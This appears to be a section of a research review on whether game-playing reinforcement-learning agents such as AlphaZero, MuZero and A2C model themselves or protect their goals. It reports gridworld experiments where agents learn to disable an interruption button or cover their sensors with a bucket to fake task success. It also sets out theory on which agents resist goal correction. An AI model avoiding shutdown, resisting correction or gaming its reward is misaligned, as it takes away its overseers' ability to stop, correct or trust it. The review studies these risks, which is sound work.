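The inputs to AlphaZero's network distinguish "mine" from "theirs", but "mine" only means "belonging to the player whose turn it is". During a search, the same network evaluates positions where it is the opponent's turn, and the grids for "mine" then hold the opponent's pieces. The input would be identical if a human player had reached the same position. "Mine" therefore marks a role in the game, and AlphaZero plays both roles in self-play.

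### Moves it might make later

AlphaZero's search represents moves that AlphaZero might make later in the game. The search picks moves for both sides, so when AlphaZero played Stockfish, it planned as if its opponent were a copy of itself. This follows from how the algorithm works.

A network can also learn to look ahead without a search. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network on its own, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one best line of play, which starts with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

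Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how much this changed the network's choice of first move. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's next move after that one would land. In one layer, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%.

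Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple model used to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe identified the square where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network's weights were random. The opponent's reply had much less effect on the network's choice, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles.

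Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh in the line, counting both sides' moves. The network also considered alternative lines. When there were two good lines and Cruz altered the squares involved in one, the network often switched to the other.

These results show that the network represents good future moves for the side to move, but not that it predicts its own behaviour. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solves, so the best next move in each puzzle is also the move the network would play.

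Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers found the correct first move but its final output preferred another. The network still represented the later moves of the correct line, and they still affected its output, even though it was not going to play that line. It seems to have worked out a good plan for the position without predicting what it would do itself.

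A sharper test would probe the network in positions where it will make a mistake on its move after next. If the probe found that mistake, this would be evidence that the network predicts its own behaviour, whereas finding the best move would mean that it only represents good chess.

### Whether simulating a policy is enough

One possible objection is that AlphaZero's search already gives it a self-model. The search uses AlphaZero's own policy to predict how the game will continue, and these predictions affect which move it plays. They stay up to date because the search always uses the latest network. On this view, it shouldn't matter that no part of the program is labelled "me".

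AlphaZero has a limited self-model, because its search contains information about how it tends to play and it uses this information to choose moves. But the search runs the policy without describing it, so the search can't evaluate what would happen if the policy were different.

Suppose AlphaZero's operators plan to swap its network for a much weaker one after the next move. Move A leads to a complicated position worth 0.6 with the current network but −0.2 with the weaker one. Move B leads to a simple position worth 0.4 with either. AlphaZero will play A, because its search uses the current network at every future position. An agent that was told of the plan and could represent a change to its own network would play B.

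This limitation rules out most of Omohundro's drives, because they require an agent to compare futures in which it is different or switched off. AlphaZero's simulations vary the moves and positions, but the same policy chooses moves in all of them until the game ends.

AlphaZero's search doesn't accurately simulate how AlphaZero will play. In a search of 800 simulations, a position several moves ahead may receive only 20. If the game reaches that position, AlphaZero will run a new search with hundreds more simulations and may choose a different move. The first search doesn't account for this later one.

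AlphaZero's search uses the same policy to find good moves for itself and for its opponent, and doesn't connect the policy with either player in particular. Running the policy in imagined positions is therefore not enough for AlphaZero to represent itself. If it were, simulating the opponent would count as self-representation too.

### A figure on the screen

In many Atari games, MuZero controls a figure, such as the explorer in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The figure is an object in the game, with properties such as a position and a number of lives. MuZero can't predict its score well without predicting what happens to the figure, so its hidden state probably contains information about the figure. But its training doesn't directly require this, and only examining the network's internals could confirm it.

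The best evidence comes from a different program, described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). Its agents learned to play Capture the Flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*. Each agent controlled one player and received only that player's view and the points on the scoreboard.

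The researchers listed 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, including "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and trained probes to read them from the agent's internal state. The agent encoded many of these facts, although nothing in its training required it to. It learned about its own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag.

The agent's internal states also formed clusters according to whether the player it controlled was returning to the game after being tagged by an opponent. The player is distinct from the agent, whose network keeps running while the player is out of the game.

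Research on Atari agents offers less evidence about self-models. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a probe of an agent that plays *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game. The probe was meant to predict where the ball would land on the agent's side of the screen. This tests whether the agent represents the ball, but not whether it represents its own paddle.

A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so a better test would also change the information and see whether the agent acts differently. Another test could show the agent two identical figures, only one of which responds to its actions. To play well, the agent would have to work out which one it controls. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) cites a suggestion that animals developed a concept of self similarly, as a by-product of learning which sensations their own movements caused.

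An agent with this kind of self-model can appear to protect itself. If losing a life lowers the score, training can favor moves that keep MuZero's figure away from enemies. But the figure's death is an event in the game, and the program that controls the figure continues undamaged into the next episode.

### What a strategy gives away

In chess, both players see the whole board, so the value of a move doesn't depend on what AlphaZero would have done in some other position. But in poker, a bet gives the opponent information about the player's cards, and how much it gives away depends on how the player bets with other cards.

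Suppose there is one chip in the pot, and a program is equally likely to hold a winning hand or a losing one. Only the program has this information. It can bet one chip or show its hand, and if it bets, the opponent can fold or pay one chip to see the hand. The program always bets with a winning hand. It also has to choose how often to bluff, or bet with a losing hand.

| Share of losing hands it bets | Chance that a bet means a winning hand | Opponent's best reply | Program's average gain |
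|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Fold | 0.50 chips |
| Half | 67% | Either | 0.75 chips |
| All | 50% | Pay | 0.50 chips |

An opponent will fold to every bet if the program never bluffs, and call every bet if it always bluffs. The best strategy is to bluff with half its losing hands. To find this strategy, the program has to account for how it would play hands it doesn't hold and what an opponent who understood its strategy would conclude from a bet.

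Unlike AlphaZero, ReBeL and Student of Games represent their own strategy as something an opponent can learn from. ReBeL is a poker program from Facebook's AI laboratory, and Student of Games is a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go as well as poker. Both do this by calculating how likely each possible hand is, for the program itself as well as its opponent, given the players' strategies and what everyone has seen so far.

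This type of reasoning can go in circles. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If each player can predict the other better than chance, each will change their move in response, making the other's prediction wrong. The standard solution is for both players to choose each move with a probability of one third.

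Demski and Garrabrant point out that game theory reaches solutions like this by dividing the world into agents and everything else, then treating the agents as a special case. ReBeL and Student of Games do the same. They represent their strategy as probabilities for different actions, but not the computer that calculates it.

### Its own limits and errors

The visit counts in AlphaZero's search record how much the search has examined each move, but not which kinds of position the network tends to evaluate wrongly.

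KataGo's developers trained its network to estimate how wrong its value for a position is likely to be, and its search can give less weight to positions where this estimate is high. KataGo therefore has a modest self-model of its errors. But the estimate may have the same blind spots as the network. If self-play rarely produces the positions that the network misjudges, the network has few examples from which to learn that it misjudges them.

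In Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate, Leela's network had the information it needed to detect its own mistakes. In 97% of cases, its value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after its policy output's preferred move. The network's later layers tended to favour quiet, safe moves over sacrifices. When the researchers pushed its internal numbers away from these preferences, the network recovered 72% of the correct moves.

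The network's policy and value outputs therefore conflicted, but nothing in the network represented the conflict. AlphaZero's search can often correct this sort of mistake without representing the policy as unreliable, because it uses the value output to evaluate the positions after both moves.

Researchers could use endgame tablebases to test directly whether a program models its own limits. They could look for positions where the program expects the same result from two moves, but one leads to a type of endgame it often plays badly. Only a program that modelled its own limits would have a reason to choose the other move.

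### A program outside its own world

An agent can try to avoid being switched off, as Omohundro's robot does, only if it represents itself as a program on a computer that people can stop. Self-awareness in Ngo's sense also requires an agent to understand that it is part of the world. AlphaZero, MuZero, ReBeL and Student of Games all lack this kind of self-model, for a reason that has little to do with how well they play.

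Demski and Garrabrant explain the boundary with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He gets information only from the screen, acts only through the controller, and can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can damage or alter her, and her own decision is one of the facts about that world.

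The standard mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If pressing a button earns a reward of 1 according to the shorter program and nothing according to the longer one, AIXI values pressing it at 0.8.

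AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. It would be an extraordinarily capable agent, but it could not represent an event that stops it from calculating. This is because every program it considers takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards, while AIXI's calculation takes place outside the world that these programs describe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted that this would eventually lead AIXI to drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens" (quoted in the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*). AIXI could avoid the anvil if it gave enough weight to a program in which all rewards stop after the anvil falls, but it would still be treating its own destruction as a long run of bad scores. It also couldn't learn from the accident, because the accident would destroy it.

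AlphaZero has the same structure as AIXI but models a much smaller world. Its search treats chess as a function from moves to results, and the program doing the search is not part of the game. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that contain computers and anvils, but AlphaZero's search covers only chess positions, none of which describes the memory that the search tree occupies.

MuZero learns its world model instead of having its contents fixed in advance by people. But the model predicts only what follows from an action inside the game, not what happens to the program making the prediction. If events outside the game affected the screen, MuZero might learn to predict them. It might even learn to avoid being interrupted without representing itself as the program that the interruption would stop.

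### Why adding the agent to its world is hard

Demski and Garrabrant describe several reasons why it is difficult to fix this by giving the agent a larger world model that includes its own computer. An agent inside its world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world. The model is also part of what it describes, which they compare to mapping a road whose builders will look at the map and then build a different route.

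Choosing between actions also becomes harder. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it can predict its own behavior well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To compare its options, it needs to work out how much money it would expect to have if it took the $5. The usual calculation divides by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero, so the result is undefined.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of an agent choosing between $5 and $10. The agent proves that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic any statement about what happens if it does therefore counts as true.

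AlphaZero avoids these puzzles because its simulator contains no copy of its code. It can try every legal move, and nothing in its model determines in advance which one it will play. So separating the agent from its world simplifies planning as well as ruling out self-protection.

An agent could include itself in its world model and still fail to recognise itself there. Ward uses an example from the philosopher John Perry: a shopper sees that someone is leaving a trail of sugar on the floor, and only later realises that he is the one doing it. A chess program whose database described the computer it runs on would be in a similar position unless it connected that computer with the one making its decisions, and used that connection when choosing what to do.

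### What researchers have looked for inside the networks

McGrath and colleagues used probes to test whether AlphaZero's network represented the concepts in Stockfish's scoring system and 116 others, such as whether a player has both bishops. The network represented many of them, although it was trained without human games. It learned the importance of material early in training, and of king safety and mobility later.

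These probes could not have found a representation of AlphaZero itself, because McGrath and colleagues defined every concept as a function of the network's input. They also divided the network's activity into recurring patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. Some patterns tracked the player's available diagonal moves and others tracked the opponent's, but the researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

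A later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that nobody had defined beforehand. It found some that were new to human chess, and four leading grandmasters tried to learn them from puzzles. These too were concepts about chess positions and plans.

None of these studies tested whether a network represents itself as a program that people trained and can stop. The argument that AlphaZero lacks such a representation therefore rests on its inputs and architecture. This argument is very strong for facts that change from game to game. The network's weights are fixed during play, so the same input always produces the same internal activity. If the input is the same whether or not the operators plan to shut the machine down tonight, that activity cannot reflect their plan.

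The argument is weaker for facts that never change, such as the fact that AlphaZero learned by self-play. The weights could in principle store such a fact without any input about it. An ordinary probe couldn't detect it, because a probe has to learn from both cases where something is true and cases where it is false. But training rewards only good predictions about chess, so it doesn't favor storing facts about the network's origins, and AlphaZero's search would have no way to use them.

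### Philosophical criteria for self-awareness

Ward lists four abilities that together make up self-awareness in an AI system:

- **Knowledge about itself:** it knows facts about systems like itself, such as how they work.
- **Self-location:** it knows which facts apply to itself, and acts accordingly.
- **Introspection:** it can learn about itself from its own internal information, without relying on its training data.
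- **Self-reflection:** it can evaluate itself as an agent in the world, and change as a result.

Game-playing programs meet these criteria only in part, and only within the game. An agent that identifies which figure it controls has a narrow form of self-location. KataGo estimates its own errors, which resembles introspection, although people designed and trained it to do so. None of the programs has general knowledge about what it is.

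Unlike game-playing agents, language models learn from text that describes computers, AI training and off switches, so they can acquire information about what they are, even if they play chess far worse than AlphaZero. Ward cites a test in which models answered questions about themselves, such as when their training data ended. The best models did better than chance but much worse than the human baseline. In other experiments, researchers trained models to make risky choices, and the models could then describe this tendency, although the training data never mentioned it.

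A system therefore need not acquire the six kinds of self-model in order. A language model may have some representation of itself as a program without ever having controlled a figure on a screen. Self-reflection would matter most for an agent's goals, since an agent that can evaluate its own goals might decide to change them. Ward knew of no tests for self-reflection in any AI system.

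## Whether these agents can revise or protect their goals

People use the phrase "change of goal" for three different events. All three could happen to a chess program:

- The program changes its own standard of evaluation, for example by rewriting its code so that every game counts as a win.
- Its trainers change the standard, for example by lowering the score for a draw from 0 to −1/3 and training the program further.
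- Training gives the program a goal that differs from its reward. If the side with more pieces won every training game, the program might learn to collect pieces, and keep doing so in positions where this loses.

A program revises its own goal only if it changes the standard by which it judges outcomes. If its trainers lower the score for a draw, they have revised the goal. A program that learned to collect pieces rather than to win hasn't revised the intended goal, because it never had that goal.

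### Where each program keeps its objective

AlphaZero's search uses the exact score when a simulation reaches checkmate, but MuZero's treats a simulated checkmate like any other hidden state and uses the network's estimate. Suppose the network estimates the value of an unusual checkmate at 0.1 when the true score is 1. AlphaZero's search would still score the checkmating move as a win, but MuZero might choose another move with an estimated value of 0.3. In Atari games, MuZero's search adds predicted rewards to a predicted value, and either can be wrong.

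*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured these errors in MuZero agents trained on the Atari game *Breakout* and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. It compared the total reward that the learned model predicted for a series of actions with the total from the real environment. If the model predicts a point on each of three steps and the game awards only the first, the error is about 2.

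The errors in MuZero's model grew when actions came from policies less like the one that had produced its training data. The search limited the harm by favouring likely moves. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that also training MuZero to predict its future observations made the model slightly more accurate but did not change the program's behaviour much.

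In an unfamiliar state, MuZero can choose actions that it wrongly predicts will score well. The scoring rules stay the same, and later training compares the predictions with actual scores again. Neither MuZero nor AlphaZero has a move that alters the scoring rules, the network's weights or the search's preference for high values.

If AlphaZero's designers lowered the score for a draw, its search would apply the new score at once wherever it reached the end of a game. The network's estimates would reflect the old score until further training updated them, so the program would temporarily value draws within the search's reach differently from more distant ones.

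### When training produces the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

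An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in other games. They trained a mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to the corner when they later put the cheese elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

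In a third game, the agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, and the agent learned to do it. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it didn't need, before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory.

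Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether these agents had goals at all or had just learned habits that no longer worked. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is heading for some destination or that it follows a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the reward's former location was goal-directed. The probability was only about 7% for the path of an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved.

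A goal-directed agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, a policy that chose its actions and a value estimate that helped train the policy. The value was highest when the character stood at the wall at the end of a level, and the coin did not clearly affect it. Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through the wall. If the policy had shared the goal implied by the value estimate, the character would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. Instead, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

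The agents in these experiments did not use search. If MuZero had trained on the same levels, it could not have learned from them whether the coin or the wall earned the points. It might then use its search and still head for the wall, predicting 10 points there. A program with an exact simulator, like AlphaZero's, would find the points at the coin whenever its search reached that far.

### Varied training and leftover goals

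More varied training can correct the wrong goal. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent that had seen the coin only in the rightmost 20% of the level during training learned to find it anywhere.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share of varied levels is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may end with this agent. In two of their three test environments, standard training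 produced the wrong goal until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the best possible score minus the agent's score. When the cheese is in the corner, the corner-seeking agent scores 1 out of 1, so its regret is 0. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent scores 0, so its regret is 1, and the training process picks more mazes like this.

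Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. Practical versions usually did better than standard training but still failed when the revealing levels were very rare. In the keys-and-chests environment, one version did worse than standard training because it misjudged the best possible score.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied maze agents retrained on new goals. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then retrained copies to reach other objects, for 108 agents in all. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

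The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a rating for each agent, much as chess federations rate players. If A's rating is 1 point above B's, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time. If B's rating is also 1 point above C's, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. When Brown and Young tested the ratings on pairs they had left out of the calculation, the ratings correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time.

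After retraining, the agents kept part of their old goal: they still valued features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents also learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

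The agents did nothing to make the old goal persist, so its persistence isn't the goal protection that Omohundro predicted. Retraining starts from the old weights, and the old preferences can survive if they don't interfere with the new reward. Trainers may therefore find a goal hard to remove even if the agent can't represent that it has one.

### Outer processes that revise rewards

In the experiments with coins and mazes, people wrote the rewards. The Capture the Flag agents of Jaderberg and colleagues had rewards that changed during training. The result of a match gives an agent little information about which of its actions helped, so each agent also had internal rewards for events that earn points, such as capturing a flag. The size of these rewards differed between agents.

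Training had two levels. At the inner level, each agent learned to maximize its internal reward. At the outer level, population-based training compared agents by their match results and adjusted their internal rewards so that they would win more often.

Suppose an agent gets such a large internal reward for tagging opponents that it neglects the flag. It loses matches, so the outer process replaces its internal rewards with a variation on a better player's. The agent's goal has changed, but the agent didn't evaluate its old goal or choose the new one. It had no action that could set its rewards, and its own learning would have kept favouring tagging.

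A successful agent's internal rewards can spread through the population without the agent trying to preserve them. The outer standard, winning the match, stayed the same throughout.

Later work also automated the design of an agent's learning rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system trained to discover what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The system found its own alternative to value functions. Although it was trained only on toy problems, the rule it produced also performed reasonably well on Atari games.

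A different team followed this in 2025 with DiscoRL. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes DiscoRL as using a neural network to generate an agent's learning targets, including targets for the probabilities of its actions. The network learns from experience across many environments, so people no longer write the learning rule by hand. An outer process improves the rule, and the agent still can't choose which rule it learns by.

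### Which agents would protect their goals

Omohundro's chess robot would refuse if someone wanted it to value checkers as well. Suppose it wins 100 games of chess a day, and after the change it would win 50 games of chess and 50 of checkers. It would then be just as satisfied with its 100 wins. But it has to decide before the change, when it values only chess, and 50 chess wins are worse than 100.

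Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, such as accepting a new goal to avoid being shut down. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adds that an agent might also change its goals to value keeping contracts, so that others will be more willing to deal with it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would protect their goals. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or policy that the agent will use at the next step. Their example is a chess program that enters its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

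The program values an action by the formula

Q = E[u + γV]

where E means the expected value, u is the utility of the next step, V is the value of everything after it and γ is the discount. Everitt and colleagues describe three types of agent, which differ in the utility function they use for u and the policy they assume when they calculate V.

Suppose the program has ten games left and will win five of them if it leaves its utility function unchanged. If it enters the command, it will stop trying and win only one. Without the discount, the three types of agent would compare the options as follows.

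| Type of agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it assumes | Value of no change | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because it will then count all ten games as perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't predict that the command will affect its play, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will make only changes that keep its actions optimal according to its original utility function.

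This result supports Omohundro's prediction for realistic agents but shows that capable optimization isn't enough for an agent to protect its goal. The agent must also predict how a change to itself would affect its later actions and judge those actions by its present goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows the effect of every possible modification, which a real agent would have to learn. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess software to make it report false wins.

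If designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the goal. It may also stop itself from exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

AlphaZero is closest to the ignorant type. Everitt and colleagues note that designers who assume a strict separation between agent and environment usually build ignorant agents. AlphaZero's search does not account for changes to the program, as in the swapped-network example. If some pawn move secretly changed its scores, AlphaZero would neither seek nor resist the change, and would play the move exactly as often as it does now.

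Learning from experience doesn't count as self-modification in this model. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods. An agent using either may prefer different actions as it learns, but it follows one fixed procedure for turning its whole history into an action.

### Learning to avoid a change

Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of taking an action a in a state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

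Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the agent takes next.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested both methods in a small grid where the agent can damage its own decision-making. Gold is worth 50 points and ends the episode. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points, but drinking it makes the agent act at random most of the time.

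Suppose a sober agent near the whisky can expect 45 points from the gold, after losing a point for each remaining step. A drunk agent, which takes much longer to reach it, can expect only 10. Q-learning values drinking at 5 + 45 = 50 points, because it assumes the agent will take the best actions afterwards. Sarsa values it at 5 + 10 = 15, because it uses the actions the drunk agent takes.

In the experiment, an agent called Rainbow, which uses a form of Q-learning, drank the whisky. When the researchers switched Rainbow to Sarsa, it learned to walk around the flask. Q-learning makes the ignorant agent's mistake of assuming that its later actions will stay the same. Sarsa avoids this mistake without predicting anything about itself, because it learns from many episodes in which the agent drinks and then staggers.

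### Interruption and the off switch

The same difference between the two methods affects whether an agent learns to avoid being switched off. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford introduced the idea of safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that it is easy to install an off switch but difficult to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid its use.

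Orseau and Armstrong considered interruptions in which an operator overrides the agent's action. Leike and colleagues summarize their finding that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, though a simple modification can sometimes make it safe to interrupt.

Suppose a robot can reach a job worth 10 points through a corridor. Half the time, an operator makes it turn back in the corridor, and it earns nothing. It could instead do a job worth 7 points without interruption. Sarsa learns that entering the corridor is worth 5 points on average, so the robot takes the other job. Q-learning still values the corridor at 10, because going forward is the best action there even if the operator sometimes prevents it.

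Leike and colleagues built a grid to test whether an agent will avoid being interrupted. The agent has to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point at each step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which freezes it until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button, but reaching the button requires a detour.

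*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses this grid and gives the length of each route as 8 steps without the button and 12 with it. An agent that presses the button always scores 50 − 12 = 38. An agent that leaves it alone scores 42 if nothing interrupts it and −100 if it freezes, for an average of −29. An agent that only maximizes its score should therefore press the button.

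Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, on the grid. Like Sarsa, A2C learns from the results of its own current policy. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions.

Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on which move it recorded. When an interruption froze the agent, the environment replaced its chosen move, left, with a move up, which kept it in place. The researchers had to make sure that Rainbow recorded the move up, so that it could learn that moving up wasted time while moving left still led to the goal. If it had recorded the move left, it would have learned that moving left often failed, and the interruption would have lowered the value it assigned to the corridor.

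### How far avoidance goes without a self-model

A2C's success with the button suggests that an agent can learn to avoid being stopped without a self-model of the kind Omohundro's robot has. A2C's input was a grid of numbers showing where everything was, including the figure it controlled. Nothing in the input described the program, its computer or the people who could turn it off. The interruption was an event in the grid, and the agent learned which actions made interruption less likely.

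The agent could learn to press the button even if an interruption really switched it off. In the game, its network kept running while the figure stood frozen, so one objection is that the "off switch" was just a trap. But suppose an interruption ended the episode after four steps, and training continued later from the recorded score of −4. Leaving the button alone would then score an average of 19, still well below the 38 for pressing it.

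Whether interrupted episodes reach the training data matters more. If trainers discarded them, the agent would learn only from uninterrupted episodes, in which leaving the button alone scores 42 and pressing it scores 38, so it would learn to leave the button alone. The same agent, without a self-model, can learn to resist interruption or ignore it, depending on which episodes its trainers keep.

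An agent can also learn to stop the game it is playing. Suppose a Tetris program loses 10 points when its blocks reach the top of the screen, and one of its actions is to pause the game. In a hopeless position, every other action leads to −10, but pausing forever leads to 0, so the program should pause. To choose this, it needs to predict what happens in Tetris after each button press, but it doesn't need a model of itself as a program.

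AlphaZero's designers ended very long chess games during training and counted them as draws. A losing player therefore benefits from reaching the move limit, and a winning player from winning before it. The network's input includes the number of moves so far, so AlphaZero could learn to do either. But if someone cuts the power mid-game, there is no result for the network to learn from.

An agent that learns by trial and error to avoid one kind of off switch may not avoid a new kind. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, A2C and Rainbow agents learned to cross a bridge over lava. When the researchers moved the bridge by one cell, both did very badly and sometimes ran straight into the lava. An agent that generalizes this poorly would probably not recognize an unfamiliar switch. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, could avoid a shutdown that had never happened before, because it could work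 out that its own operation depended on the switch.

More varied training might narrow this gap. CoinRun agents learned to look for the coin once it had appeared in enough different places. Similarly, an agent that faced many kinds of interruption during training might learn to avoid new kinds, even without representing itself as a program.

Goal protection is harder to learn this way. Suppose stepping on a certain tile makes an agent earn points for checkers instead of chess. An agent that learns from the points it receives will step on the tile if checkers earns more points. Omohundro's robot would avoid the tile because it would judge the change by how much chess it expected to play.

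In another of Leike and colleagues' experiments, agents had to water tomatoes and earned points for each one that looked watered. They could also put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato look watered. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket. Everitt and colleagues would not call this self-modification, because the bucket changed what the agents observed but did not change their reward function. But the experiment shows that agents trained on reward can learn to give up the task that the reward was meant to represent.

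## What happens when the same kind of optimizer leaves the closed game

In the grid experiments, an agent with no model of itself as a program learned to press a button that disabled an interruption, because interruptions lowered its score. AlphaZero has no such button, so it could be harmless because of the kind of optimizer it is, or just because its actions can affect so little.

One reading of AlphaZero and MuZero is that strong, coherent optimization can exist without dangerous drives. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues in detail for a view of this kind. Another reading is that the programs are harmless only because their world model, actions and objective are limited to the game. Omohundro's argument supports this second reading, because he expects drives in any system powerful enough to reason about its own operation. So does Carlsmith's view that AlphaGo lacks strategic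 awareness because its models cover only the Go board.

Both readings explain why AlphaZero has never tried to stay switched on, but they predict different behavior from a similar optimizer with a wider domain, more actions or a longer-lasting objective.

### The case for bounded tasks

Drexler starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People often cite it to warn that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a system could equally have a small one. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and a far more intelligent translator need not have one either. Staying in operation or gathering resources helps with goals that concern the future but would be wasted effort for a task that ends in a second.

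A system can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rationality without having any preferences about the wider world, so coherence does not broaden its goal. Drexler notes that a system satisfies the axioms if it does nothing, if it is indifferent between all outcomes, or if it acts only once and so has no chance to contradict itself.

Drexler also argues that strong optimization can make a system safer. Fitting a machine closely to one task removes its capacity for others, which is why a race car can't carry a load of passengers. He expects the same of AI systems if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and the objective penalizes resource use and unintended effects on people. Stronger optimization then removes side effects, along with anything else that is penalized and doesn't help with the task.

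A penalty for using resources can change what a strict maximizer does. A chess program that already wins 99.9% of its games could raise its average score by at most 0.002 with a second computer. It should still take the computer if there is no penalty, but not if the objective subtracts 0.01 for each extra computer.

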